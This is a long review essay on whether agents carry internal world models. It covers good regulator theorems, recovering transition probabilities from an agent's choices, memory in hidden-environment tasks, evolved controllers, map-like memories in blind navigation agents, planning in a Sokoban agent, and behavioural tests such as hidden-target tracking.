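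Cognitive scientists, unlike engineers, often use "internal model" to mean a set of beliefs about hidden causes, which the brain revises by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Baltieri and colleagues prove that an observer can also interpret a model in the engineers' sense this way, with lists of possibilities in place of probabilities. The observer treats each controller state as the belief that the world is in one of the states that *f* maps to it, and these beliefs change over time as a consistent reasoner's would. This Bayesian reasoning is very limited because observations never affect the beliefs. It is like following a train's progress from the timetable without looking out of the window.

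### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Virgo and colleagues drop most of these assumptions. They require only that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance. At each step the agent's internal state determines its action, the environment responds with a new state and a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response to the reading. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some set *R* of good combinations is closed, meaning that the agent and environment never leave it once they are in it. The observer can then attribute a belief to each agent state *x*:

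*ψ*(*x*) = all environment states *y* such that (*x*, *y*) is in *R*

A thermostat, for example, might have only two internal states, "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches on at 19 degrees or below, switches off at 21 or above, and keeps its current state at 20. The thermostat and room then cycle through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. So "on" stands for the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

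These beliefs change sensibly. If the thermostat is on, one step of heating brings the room to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 20, the thermostat stays on, and the attributed belief includes 20. If it reads 21, the thermostat switches off, and the new belief includes 21. The new belief is vaguer than the reading, which gave the exact temperature, but Virgo and colleagues allow this as long as beliefs never exclude a state that the evidence allows. The general proof works the same way. Because *R* is closed, the next combination is also in *R*, so the environment's new state is always among those that the agent's new state stands for.

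Every good regulator therefore "has a model", including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, which under the theorem counts as an unchanging belief that everything is in *R*. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. Something with only one possible state has zero entropy, so it carries no information about anything and fails the first criterion for a representation. The thermostat's state does carry information about the room, and it controls the heater. It can also be wrong, as when someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 degrees.

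Because the theorem allows trivial models, it can't be used to distinguish a robot with a map from a successful robot without one, such as those Brooks built. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model, and they hold that the beliefs attributed to an agent depend as much on the observer as on the agent. Another observer might choose a different goal or a different *R* and so attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

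In Ruffini's own theorem, having a model is a matter of degree. He treats the world and the regulator as computer programs, and says that the regulator contains a model if knowing its program shortens the shortest possible description of the world's program. Let *M* be the number of bits this saves, and Δ the number of bits by which switching the regulator on shortens the description of the world's output. If shorter programs are more probable to begin with, the probability of any particular pair of programs, given the output, is at most *C* · 2<sup>*M* − Δ</sup> for some constant *C*. For a pair that shares 5 bits and achieves a gain of 20, this limit is *C* · 2<sup>−15</sup>, or about *C*/33,000. Under this assumption, good regulation makes shared information likely but doesn't guarantee it. However, nobody can compute these shortest descriptions exactly, and the shared information needn't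 include a usable prediction.

### Recovering probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. Their world has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, every state can be reached from every other, and the probability *P*<sub>*ss′*</sub>(*a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* never changes. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error. This fits the definition used so far, since the estimates would let someone predict the consequences of any sequence of actions.

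The agent receives a goal along with what it has seen so far, and picks an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, and the number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, so that completing any one of several sequences is enough. The agent needn't be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, it must satisfy a regret bound, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

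probability of success ≥ (1 − *δ*) × highest achievable probability of success

For example, if *δ* = 0.25 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

The proof is an algorithm that extracts the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot gets through a sticky door on 70% of its pushes, and an investigator who doesn't know this figure wants to recover it. The robot starts elsewhere in the building, and the investigator gives it a goal with two alternatives:

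- push once where it stands, then go to the door and push it ten times in all, getting through **at most** *k* times;
- wait for one step, then go to the door and push it ten times in all, getting through **more than** *k* times.

After each attempt, the robot must return to the door and try again. It can always do so eventually, because every state is reachable and no goal has a deadline. So the only uncertainty is how many times the door opens, which follows a binomial distribution. The robot's first action shows which alternative it has chosen.

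| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | wait |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | wait |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | push |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | push |

The investigator raises *k* from zero and notes the value at which the robot switches. The best possible robot switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 = 0.7. (The algorithm as written subtracts a half from *k* before dividing, which gives 0.65.) Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers all the probabilities.

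A less capable robot may switch in slightly the wrong place. If *δ* = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative if that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At *k* = 6 it may push, because 0.350 is more than half of 0.650, and at *k* = 7 it may wait. At *k* = 5 and *k* = 8 only the better choice is good enough. It therefore switches at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

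The theorem gives a general limit on the error of the estimate *P̂*:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt. With *P* = 0.7, the limit on the error in the estimated probability is 0.145 for a perfect agent and 0.205 for one with *δ* = 0.5. With a thousand attempts, these limits fall to 0.014 and 0.020. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate probabilities built into its choices if it meets the performance bound for deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, ten attempts give a limit of about 0.01, ten times the probability, so an agent can meet the performance bound at that depth without having learned that the outcome ever happens.

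### Agents with immediate goals

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no method can get one from the agent's choices alone. An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not how likely. If one lever opens a gate 90% of the time and another 80%, the agent should pull the first, and it should do the same if the figures are 2% and 1%. The proof uses worlds in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about them.

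Longer goals are different because they can require an agent to judge which of two outcomes is likelier. The alternatives in the sticky-door problem do this, replacing the question of how likely a single outcome is. Brooks's robot Allen doesn't have to make this comparison when it backs away from an obstacle.

### How far the theorem reaches

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, and they present this as an answer to Brooks. Their experiment is better evidence for the extraction method than for this conclusion. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. With 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for goals of depth 10 and 0.155 for goals of depth 600. With 10,000 steps, it fell to 0.066 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some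 goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the method works under looser conditions than the proof requires. But these agents had explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiment doesn't show what the method would find in an agent built without one.

The theorem also doesn't settle whether π0.5, the robot controller that did well without added prediction, has learned a world model. The theorem assumes the agent sees everything, but π0.5 relies on cameras, which miss much of its surroundings. The regret bound also has to hold for each goal in a specific family, whereas π0.5's success rate on RoboTwin is an average over the benchmark's tasks. This difference matters because some networks perform well on their tasks even though the maps recoverable from their outputs are incoherent.

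### When the agent's situation is hidden

In Richens and colleagues' proof, the agent knows its goal and acts in only one environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that may be in any of several environments and has to work out which. They define the agent's memory as whatever it retains from its history, and assume that its actions depend only on this memory and the goal.

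Suppose two environments share a fork where everything looks the same, but the right action in one is wrong in the other. An agent that does well in both must nearly always go up in the first and down in the second. Since the same memory and goal always give the same chances of each action, its memory at the fork must usually differ between the two. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. It must be at least 1 − *η*₁ − *η*₂, with one *η* for each environment:

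*η* = *ε* / (*ρ* *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *g*)

Here *ε* is how far the agent falls short of the best achievable value, *ρ* is the minimum chance of being at the fork at time *t*, *γ* is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, and *g* is the value lost by a wrong action at the fork. If the agent falls short by 0.05 and always reaches the fork at step 10, with *γ* = 0.99 and *g* = 0.5, each *η* is about 0.11 and the distance is at least 0.78.

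This result concerns an actual temporary state inside the agent that carries information about the hidden environment. The agent acts on this state, which could be wrong. A task with a hidden environment is also a good example of what Clark and Toribio meant by "representation-hungry." Brooks might reply that a robot could drop a marker at the fork and read it on the next visit. The theorem allows this, because the marker would make the fork look different in the two environments, and the agent must remember internally only what it can't read off its surroundings.

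Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork, where the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in half of the episodes. An agent that always chose the same control would succeed half the time. A network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because conflicting training made it waver at the fork. Networks with memory reached 75% to 88%, and a memoryless network that received the answer as an input reached 100%. Probes trained on the networks' activations couldn't identify which version the agent was in when it first arrived at the fork. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the probes were 97% to 100% accurate for the networks with memory, and at chance for the one without.

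The chance result on the first visit means that no agent in ForkWorld can satisfy the theorem's condition. The theorem measures an agent's shortfall against the best agent for that environment, which would never need to test the controls. Nothing in the corridor reveals the swap, so no agent can have separate memories when it first arrives, and the theorem implies that an agent without them is too far from optimal. ForkWorld therefore illustrates the reasoning behind the theorem better than it tests the theorem.

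Yamin and colleagues also prove that if an agent's memory contains enough information to predict each action's value for a rich set of one-step goals, it contains enough to predict what each action will do next. The premise is close to the conclusion, because that value is an average over possible next states. In ForkWorld, a decoder given one recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. For the memoryless network, the decoder did no better than that guess.

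### A recoverable model and a stored one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy, its overall rule for choosing actions, contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The robot at the sticky door, for example, could have a table that lists a first action for each *k* from 0 to 10, with "wait" up to 6 and "push" from 7 on. The extraction algorithm recovers the number 0.7 from this table, even though the number appears nowhere in it. The table holds that information, as weights can, without any separate state that stands for how sticky the door is.

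Changing the robot's insides would reveal the difference. Altering the table's entry for *k* = 7 would change only that choice. In a robot that stores 0.7 and calculates its choices from it, replacing 0.7 with 0.3 would move the switch from 7 to 3 and change every other plan that involves the door. The algorithm's only input is the robot's choices, so it can't distinguish the two robots as long as they choose alike.

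A table of this kind soon becomes very large. The 20-state world in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 300 attempts at each, the table would need about 600,000 entries for first actions alone, while a planner could calculate them all from 2,000 probabilities. A network with limited capacity is therefore more likely to store something like the probabilities. This argument is sensible, but it isn't part of the theorem, which would hold equally for the table.

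The recovered model also needn't match what the agent believes. The regret bound concerns success in the real world, so the algorithm returns approximately the real probabilities. To recover an agent's mistaken beliefs, Richens and colleagues have to assume instead that it acts almost optimally according to its own model, which presupposes that it has one. If an agent has learned the probabilities but plans badly, it may know more than its choices reveal, and a probe might find knowledge that the algorithm misses.

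Richens and colleagues regard their method as safer than the usual practice of altering a network's activations and checking whether its behaviour follows. They argue that the usual test risks being circular, because expecting sensible behaviour after such a change already assumes a causal model inside the network. But the experimenter observes what the network does after the change instead of assuming it will behave sensibly, and a network that works like the table will fail the test.

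## Simulated agents whose whole mechanism can be inspected

A researcher has to look inside a robot to tell whether it looks up its choices in a table or calculates them. This is easiest with small simulated agents. The researcher can record every number in such an agent's controller and every fact about its world, rerun any episode exactly, and briefly cut a single connection to see what changes.

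In 1997 many such agents came from artificial evolution. The experimenter encodes controller designs as strings of characters, starts with random strings, tests each design on a task, and breeds the next generation mainly from the best scorers, with occasional random changes. Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, asked how anyone would recognize internal representations if evolution produced a machine that used them. An engineer who builds a vision system in stages has to decide what each stage passes to the next. An evolved controller may have no such stages, because the experimenter specifies only the behaviour to reward, so researchers have to find out whether it has representations.

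Cliff and Noble reviewed several evolved machines and knew of no analysis that had found a representation in the traditional sense, meaning a model of the surroundings that the machine uses to reason. One simulated robot with two light sensors could drive to the centre of a round room. Some of its network's stable states corresponded to being at the centre, but the network had no stored record of how the centre looks and no procedure for comparing such a record with the current view. Cliff and Noble cautioned that most of the researchers who built these machines already doubted that representations were useful and so may have had an interest in not finding any.

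A thought experiment adapted from Valentino Braitenberg shows why behaviour alone is a poor guide to a robot's internal mechanism. Two wheeled robots stand in a dark room when a lamp comes on. One turns towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits it, and the other turns away and rolls to a halt. In each robot, only two amplified wires connect the two light sensors to the motors. Each wire runs to the motor on the opposite side in the first robot and to the motor on the same side in the second. An engineer who saw only the behaviour might suppose that each robot compares its sensor readings with stored values and calculates a steering command.

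Cliff and Noble held that neither robot has representations, because a representation must be capable of being wrong and nothing in these machines could be. But the signal in the first robot's left wire seems capable of being wrong. A mirror on the left could make that signal strong when the lamp is on the right, and the robot would then drive into the mirror. The signal is a representation by the criteria applied to Watt's governor, but a very slight one, since it always follows the light falling on the sensor.

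Cliff and Noble also used an argument from the roboticist Inman Harvey, who treats representation as a four-part relation in which someone uses a pattern to represent something to someone. The letters "mast" represent a pole to readers of English and ointment or fat to readers of Serbo-Croat. So anyone who claims that a pattern of activity represents something to an agent has to say who reads it, and may end up imagining a smaller agent inside the first. But the reader can be a simple mechanism, like the valve in the governor. Haselager and colleagues took up Cliff and Noble's question in 2003 and concluded that cognitive science still had no empirical way to answer it clearly.

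### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Few evolved agents have had as thorough an analysis as the one that Beer (2003) describes in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. The agent moves left and right along the ground while objects fall towards it one at a time. It has to end up under circles and well away from diamonds. Seven rays fan out above it, and each gives a stronger signal the closer the object is along that ray. The signals go to seven sensory neurons, which feed five interneurons, which drive two motor neurons. The state *s* of each neuron *i* changes according to

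*τ*<sub>*i*</sub> *ds*<sub>*i*</sub>/*dt* = −*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> *σ*(*g*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*<sub>*j*</sub> + *θ*<sub>*j*</sub>)) + *I*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *τ* sets how slowly the neuron responds, *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, *g* and *θ* set how easily a neuron becomes active, and *I* is the signal from a ray. Artificial evolution set the parameters. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used for selection and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

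This agent first centres the object in its view and then moves back and forth beneath it. The swings shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, and end in a large move away if it is a diamond. Beer tested the agent on unfamiliar shapes and found that it responds mainly to width. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond about 42. The agent switches from catching to avoiding at about 33 units, although it also catches many objects about 40 units wide.

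To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped the circle for a diamond partway through its fall, or the reverse. Once the agent has firmly decided, the swap should make no difference. But as Beer made the swap later in the fall, the outcome flipped back and forth, almost until the end of the trial. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to speak of a decision before the agent has carried it out.

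Beer treats the agent and the object as one system with 16 variables, namely the 14 neurons' states and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. For each position in the agent's view, he calculated the velocity the agent would reach if the object were held there until the network settled. This velocity can be towards the object, away from it, or zero. In a real trial the object keeps moving and the neurons lag behind, so the agent overshoots the object and turns back, which produces the swings. With a circle, the agent eventually enters a region where the settled velocity is zero and loses its momentum there. A diamond is wider and crosses more rays, which enlarges the regions where the settled velocity is away from the object, so the agent moves away before it can stop.

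By the same analysis, the agent catches objects about 40 units wide because they trap it one swing earlier than circles do. If so, still wider diamonds should trap it one or two swings earlier again. Beer tested them and found two more ranges of width that the agent caught, one from about 48 to 54 units and another starting at about 59. He also predicted that briefly disabling one connection between two interneurons, just as a circle entered the trapping region, would let the agent overshoot. It did overshoot, and went on to avoid the circle.

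When Beer held a shape still 75 units above the agent, the agent centred itself under a circle and moved away from a diamond. At 50 units it did the opposite. This doesn't matter when the object falls normally, because by 50 units the agent is already under the circle or far from the diamond. But it shows that sorting circles from diamonds clearly depends on how fast the object falls and where the agent has already moved, as well as on the network's response to the shape.

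Beer found no neurons that detect circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons represents width. The same interneurons are active for both shapes. A probe might have found information about width that his charts of activity didn't show, but some of that information probably lies in the agent's position, which depends on how it moved in response to earlier sensor readings. Beer also warned against calling every internal state a representation, since almost all physical systems have internal state and can therefore respond differently to the same input.

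Beer accepted that the task is not very representation-hungry, since the object stays in view. Andy Clark, who helped coin that term, made a different point in his commentary on the work, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. He imagines a child playing the same task as a video game. She might move the wrong way and immediately know it is a mistake, yet be unable to stop. Her judgement is right even though her movement is wrong, so a wrong judgement is different from a clumsy movement. Beer's agent uses the same few neurons for both judging and moving. When it misses a circle, nothing determines whether it mistook the circle for a diamond or just mistimed its movement.

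Clark conceded that he might seem to be moving the goalposts. A system can have a representation without being aware of its own mistakes. But his example suggests looking for an internal state that researchers can identify separately from the movement it leads to.

### Information that the sensors no longer carry

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed measuring representation directly. Their measure *R* is the information that an agent's internal states *M* carry about its environment *E*, beyond what its sensors *S* carry at that moment:

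*R* = *I*(*E*; *M* | *S*) = *H*(*E* | *S*) − *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*)

The first term is how uncertain an observer remains about the environment after seeing the sensor readings. The second is how uncertain the observer remains after also seeing the internal states.

Suppose a falling block is either small or large and is moving either left or right, with all four combinations equally likely. The environment then has two bits of entropy. If the sensors currently show the block's size but not its direction, one bit of uncertainty remains, and *R* depends on how much of that bit the internal state removes.

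| Content of the internal state | Information about the environment, in bits | *R*, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the sensor reading (size) | 1 | 0 |
| The direction | 1 | 1 |
| Both size and direction | 2 | 1 |
| The direction, wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A digital camera scores zero because its sensor determines its contents, and the wired robots in the thought experiment also score zero. *R* separates the slight representations in a wire from states that can guide an agent when its sensors don't provide the information it needs. But it doesn't measure whether the agent uses those states, so a chain of neurons that passed along old sensor readings without affecting the agent's behavior could still have a positive *R*.

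The task came from work on perceptual ambiguity, in which identical sensor readings call for different responses. Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, had studied how well agents with and without internal state can cope with it. In Marstaller and colleagues' version, blocks fall diagonally through a grid, and the agent has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four sensors have a gap in the middle, and from five of the eight patterns they can produce, the agent can't tell which kind of block is above it, or whether there is one at all. It must compare readings from at least two moments, and Marstaller and colleagues report that agents without memory can't succeed at this version.

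They evolved two kinds of controller, neural networks and "Markov brains" (on-off nodes joined by logic gates), for 10,000 generations, with 200 runs of each. Average fitness and average *R* rose together in both. Eighteen of the Markov brain runs ended with perfect performance, while the best neural networks got 77 of the 80 test cases right. Markov brains also reached a higher *R*.

But two quantities that both rise for 10,000 generations will be correlated even if neither depends on the other. Comparing the finished runs is more informative. Markov brains with a higher *R* tended to be fitter, with a correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that these networks had more difficulty forming memories because they could only add up weighted inputs and pass on the result. They also mention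 that in an earlier experiment, networks with a fixed layout became fitter while their *R* stayed about the same. So *R* tracks fitness for one kind of controller, which is weaker support than the rising averages suggest.

There is some evidence that the Markov brains used what they stored. As they evolved, their sensor readings predicted less and less about their next movement, although the movements stayed about as varied, so something internal was increasingly driving the motors. *R* was higher for the state of the world one step earlier than for its present state, peaked at two steps earlier, and fell for states further back. Marstaller and colleagues connect this peak with the two steps it takes to see which way a block is moving. The agents mostly carried a record of the recent past, which is much less than a world model.

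The results also depend on which features the experimenters choose to measure. The world had 1,600 possible states, which they reduced to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was large, and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects what they thought important. Single nodes often carried information about several features, and features were often spread over several nodes.

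Even complete access to a mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. Marstaller and colleagues wrote out all the logical rules of one perfect Markov brain. These rules predict everything the network will do, but they don't explain why it works. One node is easy to interpret as a one-bit memory, because it turns on when the first sensor fires and stays on until another node turns it off. A different node is harder to interpret because it turns on under any of five conditions, the longest of which combines the states of four other nodes with its own previous state.

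### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Navigating to a place out of sight depends much more on stored information. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to do this in virtual copies of real houses. An agent might have to reach a point five metres north and two metres west of where it started. It has no vision, hearing or touch, and at each step it receives only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. Its controller is a recurrent neural network, which carries its activations over from one step to the next. Training rewarded progress towards the goal, and neither the design nor the training required the agent to build a map.

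In houses they had never visited, these blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. An agent with a depth camera, which other researchers had trained on a larger set of houses, reached it 94.0% of the time. The blind agents took longer routes, scoring 62.9% on a measure of path efficiency against the sighted agent's 83.0%. Wijmans and colleagues also tested a simple rule of heading straight for the goal and, on meeting a wall, following it to its end. With an outside hint about which way to turn at each wall, this rule always reached the goal, but its efficiency was 46%. So an agent can reach the goal without having a map, although the hint comes from someone who knows the layout.

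The blind agents depend on memory. When the researchers restricted the network to its latest observation, it almost never reached the goal. Performance improved with longer memory, up to the last thousand steps, during which an agent covers about 89 metres. A probe of the network's activations could also detect, with 98% accuracy, whether the last move had hit something, and with 96% accuracy using just ten of the network's 3,072 neurons. The agent has no collision sensor, so it can detect a collision only from having moved less than expected.

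Wijmans and colleagues transplanted the memory to find out what else it held. After one agent had reached the goal, they copied its final memory into a second agent and put that agent at the original starting point. They compare this to an experiment in which someone carried a chimpanzee around and showed it hidden food, and the animal later took shortcuts to collect it. The second agent also took shortcuts, leaving out the first agent's detours. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, which is 22 points higher than the first agent's. A better comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network moved along the same route, and its efficiency was 13 points higher than theirs in both cases. The transplanted memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it wasn't simply a list of moves to repeat.

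They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering only places within 2.5 metres of its route. On a measure of overlap where a perfect plan scores 100%, the plans averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. The difference is clear, but the plans were still inaccurate. Some of their detail also came from the drawing network, which had learned what houses are like. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the network tended to add a parallel wall to make a corridor.

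These results are strong evidence that the memory contains information about the layout, but weaker evidence about how the first agent used it. The second agent resembles a probe because it had learned to work with transplanted memories. Limiting the first agent's memory showed that it relies on distant events, but the limit removed everything from that period, not only the layout. The memory is also selective. Another network, used to reconstruct the agent's past positions, did worse on loops that had led nowhere, which helps to explain why the second agent skipped them.

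Wijmans and colleagues also tried to recover floor plans from the memories of agents with a depth camera, but found no conclusive evidence that the memories contained them. They suspect that sighted agents can use simpler solutions, as Brooks would have predicted. The blind agents faced a representation-hungry task because the experimenters had removed every sense that could have replaced a map.

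### Grid cells and the choice of model

Wijmans and colleagues suggest that mapping may be a natural solution to navigation, since animals and artificial agents both arrive at it. Biologists reason similarly about eyes, which evolved separately in jellyfish and vertebrates. An earlier and more specific example of this convergence involves grid cells, neurons in rats and other mammals, each of which fires at regularly spaced places that form a triangular pattern across the floor.

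In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues reported similar patterns in artificial networks, in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. According to Wijmans and colleagues, these patterns appeared in recurrent networks that had learned path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Banino's group then trained a navigating agent that used the resulting representation, and found that it helped. The blind agents, by contrast, received their position at every step and never had to learn to calculate it. Whether they also have grid cells is an open question.

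Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2022 that whether a network trained to track its position develops grid cells depends on choices made by the modellers. For instance, a modeller has to decide how the network should represent its position in its output during training, and the task of path integration doesn't determine that choice. If grid cells appear under some choices and not others, finding them in a network is poor evidence that the task requires them, or that rats have them for the same reason.

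Despite the objection, a particular network may still use its grid-like activity to represent position, whatever led to that activity, and researchers can test this by altering the activity. The broader idea that mapping is a natural solution to navigation faces a similar difficulty, because the sighted agents showed no clear sign of floor plans.

### Plans in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner can get stuck for good. The whole board is visible, but a push that looks good now can ruin the game many moves later. Delayed consequences like this are one of the conditions under which Kirsh expected purely reactive control to fail.

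Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent that had learned this game. The agent was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it neither a model of how the game works nor a procedure for planning with one. It might therefore have learned only which move to make in each position, like the table of first actions for the robot at the sticky door. Bush and colleagues trained probes to find concepts in the agent's activations that would be useful for planning, and traced how plans formed from these concepts. They then altered the plans, which changed the agent's behaviour. They present this as the first evidence from inside a model-free agent that such agents can learn to plan.

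During training, these plans emerged at the same time as the agent's ability to play better when given extra computation. This fits well with planning, since it helps an agent that is still working out its moves but not one that looks them up. Bush and colleagues also found that the way the plans develop strongly resembles a search that works forward from the current position and backward from the goal, along several routes at once. This finding is based on qualitative analysis, so it is less secure than the finding that the plans affect behaviour.

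The Sokoban agent provides better evidence than the blind navigators that an agent uses its internal representations. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's own activations and saw the effect on what it did, without having to train a second agent to read them. The agent's plans also provide some of what Clark found missing in Beer's agent. They exist before the moves they concern, so a researcher can compare a plan with the agent's later moves and with moves that would have solved the puzzle.

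It is less clear whether the agent has a world model. Searching for a good sequence of pushes seems to require information about what each push will do, but the agent might have learned which sequences tend to work without any separate structure that predicts where a box will end up. Altering a plan can't distinguish between these possibilities. A more direct test would be to alter whatever in the network represents the effect of a push and see whether the agent's plans change to suit the altered effect.

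## Tests that use behaviour alone

When investigators cannot look inside a system, because its owner keeps it closed or because it is a living animal, they can only choose situations and watch what it does. Any single action could have many causes, but a good test can rule out one of two possible mechanisms by using a situation in which they would produce different behaviour.

### A target behind a screen

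Suppose a camera slides along a rail and has to stay opposite a ball that rolls beside it at 20 cm per second. The camera can see 30 cm to either side. A reactive controller moves the camera to wherever the ball appears in the image, and stops if there is no ball. A predictive controller does the same while the ball is visible, but also stores its last position *x*₀ and its speed *v*. Once the ball has been out of sight for *t* seconds, the controller moves the camera to

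*x̂*(*t*) = *x*₀ + *vt*

The two controllers behave identically while the ball is visible. Then the ball passes behind a screen 60 cm wide. The table shows how far each camera is from the ball if the predictive controller has measured the ball's speed slightly wrong, as 18 cm per second.

| Seconds since the ball disappeared | Reactive controller | Predictive controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 cm | 0 cm |
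| 1 | 20 cm | 2 cm |
| 2 | 40 cm | 4 cm |
| 3 (the ball reappears) | 60 cm | 6 cm |

Only the predictive camera can see the ball when it reappears. If an investigator stopped the ball behind the screen, the predictive camera would still slide on to the far end, which suggests that it is following an internal representation of a rolling ball that is now wrong. Varying the ball's speed and the width of the screen would rule out a fixed habit, such as moving 60 cm whenever the ball disappears. A similar problem arises when sensor readings arrive late. *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model* (2009) describes how a controller can then use its memory of recent commands to work out the current state.

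Psychologists use hidden targets to test for object permanence, which *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) defines as behaving as though objects still exist when one can't perceive them. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), chicks imprinted on a virtual object that later moved behind one of two screens. They spent more time near that screen, although they had grown up in chambers where nothing ever passed behind anything else.

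The chicks' task is easier than the camera's because a chick can succeed by going to where the object was last visible. This rule fails if someone puts the object in a box and carries the box away, and Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Object Permanence using Agent Actions and Reasoning*, report that existing robot methods did poorly in such cases. It therefore helps to know how well simple rules score on a test. For this purpose, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a simulated laboratory for such experiments, supplies agents that act at random and agents that follow handwritten rules.

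### Information kept outside the controller

A system can pass a hidden-target test without storing anything in its controller. If the camera is on a heavy cart with good bearings, a reactive controller could switch off the motor when the ball disappears. The cart would coast at about 20 cm per second and arrive on time, because its motion preserves the ball's speed. Similarly, a dog that keeps its nose pointed at the right box only has to walk forwards when someone releases it.

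Robots often find such solutions. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, evolved robots to navigate a maze with two successive junctions, where they had to act on information after a delay. The robots always came to rely on actions that stored the information in their relation to the maze, such as their position in it. Relying on these actions made it easier for strategies that also used internal states to evolve. Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, describes many cases between purely reactive and purely representational agents. For example, a robot that records only its own movements may carry information about its surroundings, because the time it spent following a wall depends on the wall's length.

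An agent can also use marks in its environment as memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) measures this by comparing how much internal capacity an agent needs with and without the marks. Simulated agents learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. When the experimenters drew the shortest path to the goal, an agent with 16 learned weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. But that path was more like a signpost than a memory, because it gave the agent information it had never had. In a more relevant experiment, the path formed as the agents moved around, and Martin and colleagues found evidence that this also reduced the capacity the agents needed.

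Experimenters can close off these routes:

- **Posture.** In a task from *Towards mental time travel* (2021), a simulated agent has to stay still while objects jump out of boxes and back in. After a delay of up to 30 seconds the lids close, and the agent then has to look backwards, so it can't keep facing the right box. *Comparative behavior of primates. III. Complicated delayed reaction tests on primates* describes an older version, in which experimenters disoriented and distracted the animals during the delay. The animals' success did not depend on holding their bodies in position.
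- **Several targets.** The primate experiments also set two problems at once, which is useful because an animal can't easily point its body at two places.
- **Position and timing.** *Sooner than Expected* (2016) concerns a task meant to require one bit of memory, which simulated agents could partly solve with pre-programmed movements. It proposes exposing such tricks by changing the shape of the surroundings and starting the agents in random places.
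- **Marks.** The experimenter can erase any traces, or run the same task in a copy of the environment where traces carry no reliable information.

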